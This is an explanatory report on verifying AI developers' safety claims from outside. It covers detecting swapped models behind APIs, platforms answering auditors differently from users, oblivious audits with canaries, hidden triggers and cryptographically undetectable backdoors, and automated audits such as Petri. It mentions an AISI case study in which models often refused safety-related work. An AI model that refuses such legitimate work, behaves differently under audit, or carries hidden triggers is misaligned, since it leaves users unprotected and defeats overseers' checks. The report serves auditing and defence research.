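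The verifier then finds the temperature at which the batch's scores come closest to cancelling out, which removes most of the effect of the company's settings. It counts the answers that still score above 3 and flags the service if the count exceeds a limit. To set the limit, it runs the claimed model under 16 to 19 plausible settings, finds the count that honest batches exceed only 5% of the time under each, and takes the largest of these counts. For batches of 200 answers, the limit came out between five and eight. If the scores followed a bell curve exactly, an honest batch would contain only 0.27 such answers on average, so the limit leaves generous room for unusual settings.

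Mei and colleagues tried the test on two open models, Qwen3.8-27B and Gemma-4-31B-it. They collected 143,955 responses from 26 endpoints (addresses at which companies serve a model) that appeared to be honest and ordinary, and from six possible substitute models. They used short answers of up to 30 tokens and longer ones of up to 400. No honest endpoint triggered a false alarm in more than 6.9% of simulated audits, below the 10% limit they had set.

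The table shows how often the test caught a service that sent 10% of its requests to a substitute, using 200 requests per audit.

| Claimed model | Substitute | Short answers | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from another company | 33% | 69% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Previous release, from the developer | 42% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 73% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | Qwen3.8-Flash | 83% | 99% |
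| Qwen3.8-27B | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Gemma-4-26B-A4B | 89% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 100% | 100% |
| Gemma-4-31B-it | Qwen3.8-27B | 99% | 100% |

The test rarely misses a model from another family, but it can miss the previous release of the same model. When the developer served that release and the answers were long, the test detected it at most 7% of the time, even with 400 requests, a quarter of which went to the substitute. This weakness matters for safety audits because a developer that wants to pass off one model as another probably has an earlier or later version of the same model available.

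Mei and colleagues also ran the two older tests on short answers, after adjusting them to tolerate the same range of honest settings. Neither test caught any of the 10% substitutions the team tried. This shows how much power a test can lose when it has to allow for unusual settings. However, the team was not neutral, because it was comparing its own method with its own adaptations of rival ones.

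An audit of this kind costs under 16 cents in charges and takes a few minutes of computing. But Mei and colleagues assembled the dishonest services themselves by mixing answers from two models, so the detection rates describe simulated fraud. They also count some quantised copies as honest, so the test is not meant to catch them. The test also flags some changes that are not substitutions. One service openly adds its own standing instruction, and the test flagged it in 79% of audits with short answers and 99% of those with long ones. A safety verifier might want to know about such an instruction, since it can change which requests a model refuses.

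### When the verifier has no copy of the model

The rank-based test and API-TAIL both need the weights of the claimed model. Model equality testing needs at least a trusted source of that model's answers. A verifier can meet these conditions for an open model, but not for a closed one, whose weights only the developer holds. Most of the progress on detecting swapped models therefore does not help a regulator checking a closed model from outside.

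The verifier can still compare the developer's services with each other. Model equality testing requires only two samples of text, so one can come from the interface set up for the audit and the other from the public interface. If the samples differ, the developer needs to explain why, though the cause may be a setting and not a different model. If they match, the verifier has evidence that it is testing what the public gets, but the developer could still be running the wrong model on both interfaces.

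For the 2% claim, the verifier can also compare the compliance rates on the two interfaces directly. Distinguishing 2% on one from 5% on the other, with a 5% risk of each kind of error, takes about 800 queries to each. That is roughly twice the 385 needed to test one interface against fixed limits, because both rates are now uncertain. This comparison measures only the behaviour the claim is about, so it ignores changes in style.

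The verifier can also compare the same interface at different times. It saves the answers from the audit, sends the same prompts again a few months later, and tests whether both sets could have come from the same model. Cai and colleagues mention a 2023 study by Chen, Zaharia and Zou that tracked changes in ChatGPT's behaviour by repeated testing. A change shows that the original result may no longer apply, but it doesn't show that anyone acted dishonestly, because developers update their models all the time. The reused prompts are also no longer secret, so the verifier should add new ones.

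All these comparisons depend on the developer not recognising the verifier's queries to the public interface. If it recognises them, it can make any two interfaces match.

### Answers meant only for the auditor

*Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (Garcia Bourrée, Godinot et al., 2025) describes an audit in which a platform answers its auditor differently from its users. Suppose one developer's model complies with 2% of harmful requests from anyone, while another's complies with 2% of the auditor's harmful requests and 30% of everyone else's. An auditor that has only the audit interface receives the same kind of answers from both, so no rule for reading those answers can accept the honest developer and reject the dishonest one, however many queries the auditor sends. The auditor therefore can't tell from the answers how either model responds to users.

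A platform can often spot an audit easily, because regulators usually have to announce one in advance. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues also mention a study of Facebook's effect on political polarisation that independent scientists carried out with the company. Critics later found that Facebook's algorithm had behaved differently during the study than before it.

Most research on this kind of manipulation concerns the fairness of classifiers, programs that answer yes-or-no questions such as whether to approve a loan. The usual measure is the demographic parity gap, the difference between the shares of two groups that receive a favourable answer. The argument about a single interface applies equally to language models, but some other results depend on features of classifiers that language models lack.

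Yan and Zhang introduced "manipulation-proof" auditing in 2022. They assumed that the platform answers truthfully during the audit but may replace its model afterwards. The new model has to give the same answers as the old one to every question in the audit, because otherwise the auditor could repeat a question and notice the change. The auditor therefore has to work out how unfair a model could be while still matching all the recorded answers. If even the worst such model has a parity gap close to the one measured, the audit remains informative after a swap. Yan and Zhang showed that an auditor who knows what type of model the platform uses can sometimes achieve this with fewer queries by choosing them carefully.

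Godinot, Le Merrer and colleagues (2024), in *Under manipulations, are some AI models harder to audit?*, showed that clever choices are useless against a model flexible enough to produce any pattern of answers. Such a model can match every answer in the audit and do anything at all on the remaining questions. It could approve everyone left in one group and nobody left in the other, or the reverse. If the audit covers a share s₁ of the first group and s₀ of the second, the parity gaps of the models that fit the record span a range of

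2 − (s₁ + s₀)

out of a possible 2. An audit that covers 10% of each group leaves a range of 1.8. Only the number of questions from each group matters, so the auditor may as well pick them at random.

Making a model this flexible could in principle make it less accurate, which would discourage platforms from trying. Godinot and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy for four types of model on three datasets, covering students' exam results, criminal reoffending and income. In most cases, the version that left the most room for manipulation was within 1% of the best version's accuracy. On the two larger datasets, though, the versions that an honest platform would choose for their accuracy left little room for manipulation.

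They did not test language models, but the theorem has a simple counterpart for the 2% claim. Suppose a verifier draws 385 requests from a pool of 100,000 and accepts the result. The developer could then switch to a model that gives the same answers to those 385 requests and complies with all the others, for a failure rate of at least 99.6%. Nobody would release that model, but the example shows that the verifier has to send new requests, because repeating the old ones proves almost nothing.

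### What the auditor already knows

Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that auditors collect cases whose correct answers they already know and check the platform's answers against them. A platform that falsifies its answers to look fair will usually get more cases wrong, so the auditor flags it if its error rate is higher than a competent model's should be.

The auditor has to keep these cases secret, because a platform that knows them can look for answers that are both fair and accurate enough to pass. In experiments with employment records and photographs of celebrities, platforms could hide differences of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups even when the cases were secret. Increasing the sample to as many as 5,000 cases let the auditor reduce the hidden unfairness to zero in only one of the four settings tested, where the task was to tell whether a person was smiling. Any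 competent model makes few mistakes on such an easy task, so falsified answers are noticeable.

This method works poorly for the 2% claim. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues show that the auditor cannot detect manipulation if the correct answers are perfectly fair, because falsifying answers then makes the platform look no less accurate. A safety test has the same problem, since the correct response to a harmful request is always to refuse. A developer that replaces harmful answers with refusals moves closer to what the auditor expects. The verifier could mix in harmless requests that merely sound dangerous, which would expose a developer that refuses everything during the audit, but not one that can tell the two kinds of request apart.

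An independent source of answers is more useful. The auditor might obtain answers that the platform gave to ordinary users through a second interface, from volunteers, or from accounts it has opened under other names. Even a few of these would let it compare them with the answers the platform gave to the same questions in the audit.

### Hiding which answers count

In 2025, Reuters reported that Meta had tracked the search terms that Japanese regulators were using to look for scams in its public library of advertisements. The company repeatedly ran the same searches itself and deleted the advertisements that came up. The regulators saw a cleaner service without Meta having to check all its advertisers. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, use this case to argue that auditors should hide their questions. Their protocol,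 called R²esPIR, works as follows:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a large set of candidate questions.
2. The provider answers all of them and sends the auditor a short value that commits it to those answers.
3. The auditor picks some of the questions at random and retrieves the answers without revealing which ones it picked.
4. The auditor works out the score from the answers it has retrieved.

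The third step uses private information retrieval, a cryptographic technique for fetching a database entry without the database's owner learning which one it was. The auditor sends an encrypted list with a one in the position it wants and zeros everywhere else. The provider multiplies the encrypted list by the whole database without decrypting the list, and the result decrypts to the chosen entry. A retrieval from a one-gibibyte database takes about 0.12 seconds. The provider doesn't have to change its model, and the auditor sees no more answers than it would in an ordinary audit.

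Secrecy alone does not stop a provider from lying, because it can falsify answers throughout the candidate set. The auditor therefore includes k check questions, or canaries, to which it already knows the true answers. It might have put them to the provider's public interface earlier. Suppose that the provider has falsified m of n answers. If it cannot recognise a canary, the chance that it has falsified that particular answer is m/n. It may recognise some of them, so let q be the probability that a canary goes unnoticed. Each canary then exposes the provider with probability q·m/n and misses with probability 1 − q·m/n. If the canaries are independent, all k of them miss with probability (1 − q·m/n)ᵏ, so the auditor detects the manipulation with probability

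P = 1 − (1 − q·m/n)ᵏ

In an oblivious audit, n is the size of the whole candidate set. One worked case uses COMPAS, a dataset on criminal reoffending in the United States, and a provider that wants to hide half of the gap between racial groups. In an ordinary audit with 1,389 questions, the provider has to falsify 39 answers, or 2.8%. If q is 0.8, 50 canaries catch the provider 68% of the time. For an oblivious audit with 2,778 candidates, Godinot and colleagues give the number of falsified answers as 156, or 5.6%, and 50 canaries with the same q catch the provider 90% of the time.

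The probability of detection depends on the share of answers the provider falsifies, so doubling the size of the candidate set would double the falsifications without changing that probability. The share rises because the provider cannot see which questions the auditor will pick and needs a safety margin against an unlucky draw. In every case that Godinot and colleagues report, this margin is so large that the provider has to hide the entire gap instead of half of it. A provider willing to accept a 50% chance of failing the audit could do without the margin, and would be no easier to catch than in an ordinary audit.

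The formula also applies to language models, because it depends only on the share of falsified answers. Suppose a developer's model complies with 5% of harmful requests, and a verifier samples 385 answers and allows 12 failures. If the developer can see which 385 requests are sampled, it will find about 19 failures and must falsify seven, or 1.8% of the answers. With q at 0.8 and 50 canaries, the verifier has a 52% chance of catching it. If the sampled requests are hidden among 18,445 candidates, the developer must lower the compliance rate across all of them to 2% to be 95% sure of passing. It then has to falsify about 553 answers, or 3%, and the verifier's chance of catching it with 50 canaries rises to 70%. To raise that chance to 95%, the verifier needs 124 canaries.

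These figures depend heavily on q, which nobody has measured; 0.8 is an assumption. If the developer recognises nine canaries in ten, the verifier catches it only 31% of the time with 124 canaries. The verifier also needs a source of true answers. If it can query the public interface without the developer noticing, it could send 385 harmful requests and measure the rate directly. Hiding the audit questions is therefore worthwhile mainly when the verifier can get some true answers, but fewer than 385. Because a language model's answers vary from run to run, a single mismatch does not prove fraud.

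The developer also knows all the candidate requests, so, as in the spot check, it could train its model to refuse them and then answer truthfully. Godinot and colleagues acknowledge that their protocol does not prevent every kind of manipulation and that the candidates must represent real use. The auditor could avoid sharing a list by having the provider run the model on encrypted questions, but Godinot and colleagues consider this too slow and restrictive.

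### Why statistics cannot rule out switching

*Trust from afar*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), examines how many queries a verifier needs to notice that a remote model differs from a trusted copy. The experiments use fine-tuned, compressed and backdoored versions of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, as well as versions that adapt to the test. The choice of queries mattered more than the kind of change. One version switched its behaviour to defeat queries made of repeated tokens, but the verifier could detect it with a single query of a mixed kind. A backdoored version passed every ordinary set of queries and was detected with a single query designed around its trigger. This result is less encouraging because the verifier has to know something about the trigger to write that query.

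A verifier cannot detect through queries alone that a developer runs the claimed model during the audit and a different one the rest of the time. The answers the verifier receives come from the claimed model, so they follow exactly the distribution expected under H₀, and a statistical test will flag this developer no more often than an honest one. *Trust from afar* therefore proposes attaching a zero-knowledge proof to each answer, to show that it came from the model the developer committed to. Cai and colleagues instead consider secure hardware that reports which model it is running. Either method has to cover the answers that ordinary users receive, because a developer that provides this evidence only to the auditor can still serve another model to everyone else.

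## Which unsafe behaviour can queries miss, and would reading the weights reveal it?

Even if a developer serves the named model to everyone, the model may behave badly on inputs the verifier never tried. Somebody may have planted a backdoor, which is behaviour set off by a trigger in the input. A trigger can also arise by accident, for instance when a model has learned to refuse harmful requests in English but not in a less common language. A verifier with only query access sees either kind of behaviour only if it sends a request that contains the trigger.

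### Rare in the test, common in use

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* (Srivastava, 2026) calculates how wrong a verifier can be when a trigger is rare in the test and common in real use. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose test data contain almost no snow, but whose owner lives in a snowy region and drives in snow on nearly every trip.

Let ε be the share of test requests that contain the trigger and δ the share of real requests that do. The model fails at rate ℓ₀ without the trigger and ℓ₁ with it. The loss gap, L, is the difference between these rates. In real use, the model fails at rate δℓ₁ + (1 − δ)ℓ₀.

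Suppose the developer's model complies with 2% of harmful requests that lack the trigger and 92% of those that contain it, so L = 0.9. The trigger appears in one test request in 1,000 (ε = 0.001) and one real request in ten (δ = 0.1). The model therefore complies with 2.09% of requests on the test and 11% in use. A verifier that samples 385 test requests and allows 12 failures would usually accept this model.

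Srivastava's lower bound on the verifier's error compares two models:

1. One model has the trigger. The other is safe, and behaves identically except that it ignores the trigger. Their failure rates in use differ by δL, which is nine percentage points in the example.
2. The verifier draws m requests from the test. With probability (1 − ε)^m, none of them contains the trigger. The two models then behave identically on every request, so the answers hold no clue to which model produced them.
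3. The verifier has to report some estimate of the failure rate in use. If the estimate is closer to the wrong model's rate, it is off by at least δL/2.
4. If the two models are equally likely, a verifier with no clue picks the wrong side half the time. Its average error is therefore at least (1 − ε)^m × ½ × δL/2.

The verifier's expected error on at least one of the two models must be as large as this average, so it is at least

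(δL/4)(1 − ε)^m

With 385 queries, (1 − ε)^m is 0.68 and the bound is 1.5 percentage points. The bound can be tightened to 3.1 points because an estimate between the two rates has errors that add up to exactly δL, so the average error when the queries give no clue is at least δL/2 rather than δL/4.

The bound shrinks as m grows, because the verifier becomes more likely to draw a request with the trigger. On average, it draws the first one after 1/ε requests. It needs about ln(1/η)/ε requests to draw at least one with probability 1 − η. For ε = 0.001, that is 2,996 requests for a 95% chance, which follows the rule of three, and 4,606 for a 99% chance.

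A verifier can draw a request containing the trigger without discovering the trigger. Srivastava assumes that a triggered answer looks completely different from a safe one. In the running example, 2,996 requests would produce about 60 ordinary harmful answers and three triggered ones, and the total would not look odd. The verifier would have to read the failures and notice that three of them shared a language, a phrase or a topic.

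### Whether clever questioning helps

A verifier need not draw its requests at random. It can choose each one in light of the earlier answers, as people do when they search for jailbreaks. Srivastava shows that this does not help against the worst kind of trigger, one that is scattered over all possible inputs without any pattern. Each new input then has the same probability ε of being a trigger, whatever the earlier answers were. The chance that any of m queries hits one is at most mε, and the expected error for the worst model is at least

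(εL/4)(1 − mε)

This bound contains ε where the bound for random sampling had δ, which makes it far weaker. In the running example with 385 queries, it guarantees an error of only 0.014 percentage points, and beyond 1,000 queries it guarantees nothing. The bound is weak because triggers scattered at random are, on average, as rare in real use as in the test. The theorem therefore shows that clever questions find such triggers no faster than random ones, but it doesn't show that missing them would matter much. The proof also assumes that real use is spread over far more inputs than the verifier can try. If a few hundred requests made up most of real use, the verifier could send them all.

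Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026), in *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, reach a similar result for claims that a model is right about every case. They consider models that take n-bit inputs and could be built from a limited number of logic gates, with the limit high enough to allow M hidden errors. In the worst case, a verifier needs on the order of 2ⁿ/M queries to tell a perfect model from one with M errors. That is about 10²⁴ queries if the inputs are 100 bits long and the model is wrong about a million of them. The result holds even if the verifier makes more queries than there are bits in the model's description.

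Real models are not necessarily the worst case. Training tends to make a model respond to features that many inputs share, so a model that complies with harmful requests in one dialect may partly comply in a related one. A verifier can use such near misses to search for the trigger, but a trigger without a pattern produces none. Srivastava acknowledges that the bounds apply to specially constructed models and do not imply that typical trained models behave like them. This is reassuring about accidental triggers but much less so about planted ones, such as those researchers have put into language models, because whoever plants a trigger can choose one that produces no near misses.

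Knowing how real use might differ from the test also helps the verifier. Wu and colleagues consider a verifier that must estimate a model's average failure rate in each of several known settings, such as different countries or groups of users. It could test each setting separately, or draw one set of samples from a mixture of them and reweight the results for each setting, giving more weight to answers whose requests are more common in that setting than in the mixture. The second method needs a number of samples proportional to 1 + V, where V measures how far the settings lie from the best mixture.

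In the running example, suppose the verifier knows that 0.1% of test requests and 10% of real requests are in a particular language, and that requests within each language are otherwise alike. If it draws half its sample from test requests and half from real requests, 1 + V is only 1.05, so it can estimate both failure rates with only slightly more queries than it would need for one. Once the verifier knows which language to check, that language's rarity in the test hardly matters. This method helps with conditions the verifier can think of in advance, such as snow or a dialect, but not with a secret phrase.

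### Triggers the verifier cannot produce

Srivastava's next theorem describes a trigger that appears in every real request but that no feasible number of queries will find. The theorem assumes that trapdoor one-way functions exist. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse without a secret, called the trapdoor. Cryptographers widely believe such functions exist, but nobody has proved it.

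In this theorem, whoever runs the deployed system holds the secret and uses it to add a trigger to every real request, so δ = 1. The share of test requests with a trigger is 2⁻ⁿ for inputs of length n, which is effectively zero. In any realistic amount of time, a verifier without the secret cannot distinguish the unsafe model from a safe one noticeably better than by guessing.

The theorem holds only if the verifier cannot compute triggers itself. The model recognises a trigger by performing some calculation, and a verifier that could run that calculation on inputs of its choice could make triggers without knowing the secret. Srivastava therefore assumes that the verifier cannot run it. Strictly, the verifier must also be unable to guess a trigger, because some one-way functions have a few inputs whose outputs anyone can guess.

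The model contains the calculation that recognises the trigger. A verifier who read the weights and located that calculation could run it, and the theorem would then no longer guarantee that the trigger stays hidden.

The arrangement requires somebody to insert the trigger into users' requests. A developer could do this in the same way that developers routinely add their own hidden instructions to what users type. Everyone would still be using exactly the weights that the verifier had tested, so evidence about which weights are running would not reveal the deception unless it also covered everything the model receives as input.

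### A flawed comparison with white-box access

Srivastava also offers a theorem about white-box access, which appears to show that a verifier who can read the weights escapes the limits on queries. This verifier has a probe, a program that examines the model's internal state and reports whether the current input contains the trigger. The probe's quality γ is its sensitivity (the share of trigger inputs it flags) plus its specificity (the share of other inputs it clears) minus one. A probe that gets 90% of both kinds right has γ = 0.8.

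According to the theorem, the verifier can estimate the failure rate in use to within ε_R, with failure probability η, if it has this many samples:

m ≥ 18 ln(12/η) / (γ²ε_R²)

The theorem assumes that only the white-box verifier has samples from real use, so it doesn't show that white-box access is decisive, even though the formula does not contain the trigger's rarity in the test. A query-only verifier with those samples could send them to the model, judge the answers and count the failures. By Hoeffding's inequality, about 740 queries would be enough to estimate the failure rate to within five percentage points with 95% confidence. For the same precision at γ = 0.8, the theorem requires about 61,700 samples from real use and as many again from the test. Using the probe only to estimate how common triggers are would still take about 1,150 samples, because the verifier has to allow for the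 probe's mistakes.

The theorem also relies on a faulty correction for those mistakes. Suppose the probe's sensitivity and specificity are both 0.9 and 10% of real requests contain the trigger. The probe correctly flags 9% of all requests and wrongly flags another 9%, so only half the flagged requests contain the trigger. The average loss over all flagged requests is therefore halfway between ℓ₁ and ℓ₀. The correction should recover ℓ₁ from this average, but it produces about 0.56ℓ₁ + 0.44ℓ₀.

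In the running example, it would put the failure rate on triggered requests at about 52% instead of 92%. The matching correction for ℓ₀ is also wrong, and the final estimate of the failure rate in use converges to 3.1%, but the true rate is 11%. This error exceeds the promised five points, and taking more samples will not remove it. The result is even worse if the verifier measures these losses on test requests, as the theorem specifies, because few of those requests contain the trigger.

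The mistake is in the proof that the correction is unbiased. The proof multiplies the two averages by the shares of requests that the probe flagged and cleared, but the formula given to the verifier omits these shares. If the verifier includes them and divides by the right quantities, it gets the correct values of ℓ₁ and ℓ₀. But when it combines these into an overall failure rate, every term involving the probe cancels, leaving the plain average of the losses in the sample, which the query-only verifier would have calculated from its 740 answers anyway.

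The paper has a similar slip in a smaller extension of its results to triggers that change the model's answers only some of the time. The extension multiplies the bound for clever questioning by 1 − c, where c measures how recognisable a triggered answer is. When the answer is perfectly recognisable, c is 1 and the bound becomes zero, but it should match the original theorem in that case.

These mistakes do not affect the bound for random sampling. Clever questions still cannot find a patternless trigger, and a verifier still cannot find a secret trigger that it can neither compute nor guess. The paper does not show that reading the weights overcomes these limits. The improvement in its comparison comes from samples of real use, which a verifier checking a model before release usually does not have. It would also be hard to obtain a probe of known accuracy, because measuring a probe's sensitivity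 requires a collection of triggers, and a verifier that had those would already have found the hidden behaviour.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Cryptographers have studied whether a developer can hide a backdoor in a model. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) give the example of a bank that hires an outside company to build a program for approving loans. The company secretly keeps a key that lets it get any application approved by altering it slightly, and sells this service to applicants. The bank tests the program on past applications and finds nothing wrong.

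They define two ways such a backdoor can be undetectable. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can tell the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if the same holds for an algorithm that receives the model's complete description, including every weight. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, which excludes trying every possible key.

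Their result for query access is that, if one-way functions exist, every procedure that trains a classifier has a backdoored version that is black-box undetectable. Most of modern cryptography relies on one-way functions, so a verifier that could reliably detect these backdoors by queries could also break much of the encryption in everyday use. The backdoors are also non-replicable, which means that seeing inputs that activate them does not help anyone without the key, such as a regulator investigating an incident, to make new ones.

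The developer's 2% claim can be true of a model with an undetectable backdoor, because the inputs that activate the backdoor must be too rare in the test population to measurably change the failure rate. Goldwasser and colleagues show that such backdoors instead undermine claims that a model is robust, meaning that small changes to an input do not change its answer. For any training method that produces perfectly robust classifiers, a developer could produce a classifier that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one, even though every input has a slightly changed version that it misclassifies.

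### What changes when the verifier reads the weights

The guarantee for query access does not by itself extend to a verifier who reads the weights. For example, if a program responds to a long random password, nobody will guess it by typing, but anyone who opens the program may find the password written in it. With the general backdoor of Goldwasser and colleagues, even someone who reads the model's full description cannot efficiently find an input that activates the backdoor. But the researchers made no effort to conceal the mechanism, so a reader might recognise that the model contains a backdoor without being able to activate it. A regulator could reasonably reject the model for that reason.

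White-box undetectability is harder to achieve, and the known results all restrict the kind of model or add assumptions. Goldwasser and colleagues proved it for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer of random features, meaning that the layer's weights are chosen at random and stay fixed during training. For one kind, they assume that certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) are hard to solve, an assumption that also underlies encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. For the other, they assume that a particular kind of faint pattern in random data is hard to detect (the sparse PCA problem). In both cases, a dishonest developer can run the agreed training procedure on the agreed data and tamper only with the random numbers. An auditor who received the weights, the training data and the random numbers would still not detect the tampering.

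*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) explains why this does not apply to the models people use. When the honest weights come from a known random distribution, the auditor has the precise task of deciding whether the weights came from that distribution or from a tampered one. The weights of a fully trained model have no known distribution, so there is no exact distribution for tampered weights to match. Today's large language models also have many layers, and developers train nearly all of them.

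*Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues, 2024) removes the restriction to single-layer networks by making a stronger assumption, that the developer obfuscates every model before releasing it. Obfuscating a model means rewriting it so that it gives the same answers but is very hard to understand. If one-way functions and a powerful form of this technique called indistinguishability obfuscation both exist, then a developer who obfuscates the model after training can add a white-box undetectable and non-replicable backdoor, whatever the training procedure. The version for language models also requires a way to hide information inside ordinary text.

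A developer might have honest reasons to obfuscate a model, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data, but known methods of indistinguishability obfuscation are still far too slow for practical use. A regulator that received obfuscated weights would know they were obfuscated. It could not tell whether the model contained a backdoor, but it could refuse to certify any obfuscated model. The theorem is therefore a reason to specify the form in which a developer must hand over its weights.

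Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, proved a stronger kind of undetectability for a class of deep networks. The backdoored and honest models are so close in distribution that even an observer with unlimited computing power could hardly tell them apart. The remaining difference shrinks as the first layer compresses its input more. The theorem covers networks whose first layer has fixed random weights and compresses the input, whose remaining layers neither magnify nor shrink differences too much, and whose inputs are whole numbers within a limited range.

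This backdoor gives its owner pairs of very different inputs that the network maps to almost the same output. That could defeat a system for recognising faces or matching images, but it does not make a model answer harmful requests. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that one of the single-layer backdoors from 2022 gives its owner no special power, because someone without the key can efficiently find stronger misleading inputs than the key provides. Their own construction provably gives the owner a large advantage, under standard cryptographic assumptions.

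| Result | What the observer sees | Models covered | Assumptions behind the hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | Answers to queries | Any classifier | One-way functions exist |
| Goldwasser and colleagues (2022) | All weights and training data | Two kinds of single-hidden-layer network | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Kalavasis and colleagues (2024) | All weights | Any network obfuscated before release | Indistinguishability obfuscation and one-way functions exist |
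| Bogdanov and colleagues (2026) | All weights | Deep networks that meet the three conditions | None |

None of these results proves that a developer can hide a backdoor from someone who reads the weights of an ordinary large language model released without obfuscation. No result proves that such a reader would find one, either. The research is moving towards more realistic models, though. Bogdanov and colleagues mention another 2026 result that applies to already trained image classifiers, assuming sparse PCA is hard.

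### What weight access is worth

In theory, then, a developer loses its general guarantee of hiding a backdoor if the verifier can read the weights. Any classifier could contain a backdoor that no amount of querying would detect. A verifier with the weights may find a crude password or an added mechanism. To be sure of escaping notice, the developer has to use one of the special kinds of network, or obfuscate the model and accept the suspicion that this causes.

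Access to the weights also lets a verifier answer some questions that no number of queries could. Suppose one tiny network multiplies its input by 2 and then by 3, and another multiplies it by 1 and then by 6. Both multiply by 6, so no query can distinguish them. But if both receive the same small training step, the output of the second changes nearly three times as much. Two language models could likewise give identical answers today and behave very differently after a customer has retrained them. A verifier with the weights can retrain a copy and test how its behaviour changes.

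Retraining is a less reliable way to remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that any network has a counterpart of similar size that gives exactly the same answers but does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A developer could therefore supply a backdoored model that further training would not repair, although a verifier would probably notice that training had no effect.

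Finding no backdoor in the weights proves little unless there is reason to think one would have been visible. The verifier might instead supervise the training. If both sides have agreed on the procedure and data, the developer could prove that it followed them. But Goldwasser and colleagues show that this proof is not enough, because a developer can plant a backdoor just by tampering with the random numbers used in training. The verifier would have to supply those numbers or get proof that they were truly random. Goldwasser and colleagues consider this approach workable when the developer only provides computing power, but much harder when the developer also contributes the expertise, as AI developers do.

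### Catching or removing a backdoor in use

A defender that cannot find a trigger in advance may still recognise one when it arrives. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, study this as a game. The attacker starts with an honest yes-or-no function and receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger. It must produce a second function that answers differently on the trigger but agrees with the honest one on all but a share ε of inputs. The defender gets either the honest function with an ordinary input or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which. The rules don't let the attacker choose the trigger, because the defender could not then tell the altered function from the original.

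The defender can win by learning from the function's outputs on random inputs, predicting the correct output for the suspicious input, and comparing that prediction with the actual output. If the backdoor is rare, the random examples will seldom include a corrupted output. The defender repeats the prediction with fresh examples and takes a majority vote. Rarity therefore helps this defender, but it makes the trigger harder for a verifier to find through queries.

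With unlimited computing power, the defence works reliably if ε is much smaller than 1/d, where d is the VC dimension. This is the largest number of inputs on which functions of the given type can produce every possible pattern of answers. A large language model is so flexible that d would be enormous, so the defence would cover only extremely rare backdoors.

The defender in this game may read the function's full description, but the voting strategy never uses it. For decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, Christiano and colleagues found a much faster defence that takes no longer than running the tree once. For general programs of moderate size, they prove that no efficient defence exists, even with the full description, because the attacker can obfuscate the program. The proof assumes indistinguishability obfuscation and related cryptography.

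Another reply, which Goldwasser and colleagues considered in 2022, is to make the backdoor harmless without detecting it. The user runs the model on several copies of each input, each with different random noise added, and averages the answers, so that a small, carefully chosen alteration loses its effect. This works only if the noise is larger than the alteration. A developer that knows how much noise the user will add can design a backdoor that needs a larger alteration. The user could add more noise, but that makes the answers less accurate.

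*Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) describes a stronger method for some tasks, based on an old technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program for adding numbers is wrong on a random 15% of sums, and a user wants x + y. The user picks a random number u, asks the program for x + u and for y − u, and then asks it to add the two results. The chance that any of these three steps goes wrong is at most 45%, so the user can repeat the calculation with new random numbers and take the most common answer. Sabotaging the program on one particular sum achieves nothing, because the user never asks for that sum directly.

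The same idea provably removes backdoors from models using queries alone, provided that the correct answers are close to a function with a suitable mathematical pattern, such as a linear or polynomial function of the input, or a yes-or-no function that a shallow decision tree could compute. The user can check everything the method assumes about the model, such as its average accuracy. Deployment would be safer, but the verifier would still not know whether the developer had lied, and any certificate would have to describe the corrected system, not the original model. For the harmful requests in the running example, the difficulty is finding such a pattern. It is hard to see how anyone could break a request for nerve-agent instructions into random, unrelated requests whose answers would together show whether the model ought to refuse.

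## Do simulated deployments show how a model behaves in real use?

Many developers now sell their models as agents, which run commands, edit files and send messages for hours with little supervision. Single-request tests cannot show how a model behaves over such a long task, but a verifier can simulate the setting in which the agent will work and watch what it does there. The simulated setting may be a workplace, a computer network or a conversation with an invented user, and it may start from a recording of real use.

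In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, published in April 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, ran four models as coding assistants in a mock AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research. It confirmed no sabotage, but some of the models often refused to do safety-related work. When a model refuses, the verifier has no evidence of what it would have done if it had accepted the work.

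### How an automated audit works

Writing such scenarios by hand is slow, so researchers increasingly have other models write them. One leading tool is Petri, which Anthropic released in 2025. The Decoder reported that Petri's first tests, on 14 leading models, revealed deception and other problems. Anthropic has since handed Petri to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, to keep it independent of any AI developer.

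An audit involves three models. The target is the model under test, the auditor plays everyone and everything the target meets, and the judge scores the result. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* and *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) describe the process, which runs as follows:

1. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a plain-language description of the scenario and the behaviour to look for.
2. The auditor turns the seed into a scenario, with instructions for the target, a message from a user and a list of tools the target can call.
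3. The target replies or calls a tool. No real tool runs, so the auditor makes up the output, such as the contents of a file or an error message.
4. The auditor continues for many turns. If one approach leads nowhere, it can roll the conversation back and try another.
5. The judge reads the transcript and scores it against a fixed rubric.

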